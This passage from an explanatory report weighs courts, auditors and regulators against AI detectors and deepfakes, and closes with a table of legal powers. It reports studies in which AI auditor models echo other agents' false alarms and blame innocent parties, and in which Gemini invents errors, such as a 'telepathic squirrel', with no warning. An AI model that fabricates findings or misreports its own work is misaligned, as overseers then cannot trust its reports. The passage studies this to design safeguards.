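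### When a party claims that evidence is fake

The committee has also drafted a rule for disputed deepfakes but is holding it in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 respondents reported dealing with deepfake issues.

Under draft Rule 901(c), a party would need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated a video with generative AI before it could force an inquiry. The side relying on the video would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than courts usually apply.

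Neither the draft nor its note explains whether a detector's score would be enough to start an inquiry. If few of the videos offered in court were fake, most inquiries started on a detector's flag alone could concern genuine videos. Judges could avoid this by also asking for other signs of fabrication, such as a missing original file or conflicting versions.

Evidence rules don't apply to university hearings. When a court reviews a hearing, as in Orion Newby's case against Adelphi, it may look only at the procedure and not test the detector.

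### Whether AI can do the auditing

Auditors of a large platform may have millions of decisions to examine, so they have good reason to want help from AI. But an AI auditor that only repeats another system's output adds no independent check.

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested for this in a simulated supply chain. Six AI agents each completed one step and filed a report, in which they could raise an alarm and name the step where they thought a fault had begun. Another AI model then read the reports and tried to find the source of any fault.

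In runs where there was no fault but an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent company 34% of the time with one set of agents and 63% with another. It made no accusations in the 7,996 fault-free runs without an alarm.

The auditor also did poorly when there was a real fault but no agent had identified its source. With agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini, it found the source in only 4.1% of these runs, compared with 20% for a random guess among the five possible steps. The same auditor found the source in 60.3% of them when it was given the original documents instead of the reports.

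Arslan then deleted a single line from each report, the one naming the suspected source. Accuracy in the runs where the agents had been wrong rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. Where they had been right, it fell from 70.5% to 55.7%. The overall effect depends on how often the agents are wrong:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × 41.2) − (share right × 14.7) percentage points

With these figures, removing the line helps if the agents are wrong more than about 26% of the time. Two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also did better without the line when the agents were wrong.

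Arslan's experiments used invented companies and a few models, and the comparison with the deleted line wasn't in the original research plan. In a second simulation, about software development, removing the line had no clear downside. Neither simulation involved a deepfake or text detector. Still, an AI system that reviews a detector's flags should probably see the essay or video before the score, as South Korea's election staff did in 2025.

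An AI auditor can also invent its findings. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted spelling mistakes, reversed claims and absurd phrases in academic papers and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. The table shows the results.

| Test | Papers | Planted errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 6 | 50% |
| Small batches | 10 | 30 | 60% |
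| Large batches | 48 | 144 | 2.8% |

In the large batches, the model produced neat tables of errors that weren't in the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel", and its output included no warning of a problem.

The study's design casts doubt on Parekh and colleagues' explanation that scale caused the drop. The two small batches contained seven and three papers, and each large batch contained eight. The model found 71% of the errors in the batch of seven, and one extra paper is unlikely to explain a fall to 2.8%. The model also had to fetch every paper from a web address, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that it may have failed to retrieve some. They tested one model, now an older one, and scored one run of each type.

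The invented findings are a serious problem whatever caused them, because they looked just like the real ones. A simple text search would have exposed them. Someone using AI to audit a detector could require the AI to name the file behind each mistake it claims to find, then check that file. They could also plant 20 known mistakes in the records and count how many the AI finds. An AI that finds 60% of errors should find about 12 of them, while one that finds 2.8% would probably find one or none.

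Under the Digital Services Act, the auditing organisation must issue the audit report and take responsibility for it, whatever software it used. AI is therefore more useful for running tests and sorting records than for deciding whether a tool passes.

### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Access | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC action on advertising claims | A misleading or unsupported claim | Company records and test data | An order, with penalties if the company breaks it |
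| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Supply or use of a system for a listed purpose, from December 2027 for stand-alone systems | Documentation for national authorities, sometimes source code | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Digital Services Act audit | Every year, for the largest platforms | Internal data and premises, for an auditor the platform pays | A published opinion, and fines of up to 6% of turnover if the Commission finds a breach |
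| Digital Services Act researcher access | An approved application | Data needed for the approved study | The same fines if a platform unlawfully refuses |
| Take It Down Act | Failure to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request | FTC investigation of the platform's compliance, with no required test of its software | More than $50,000 per violation |
| US Rule 702 | An expert relies on the tool in federal court | What the expert discloses and says under questioning | Exclusion of the evidence |
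| Proposed US Rule 707 | AI output offered without an expert | Proof of reliability, normally from an expert | Exclusion, but the rule isn't in force |
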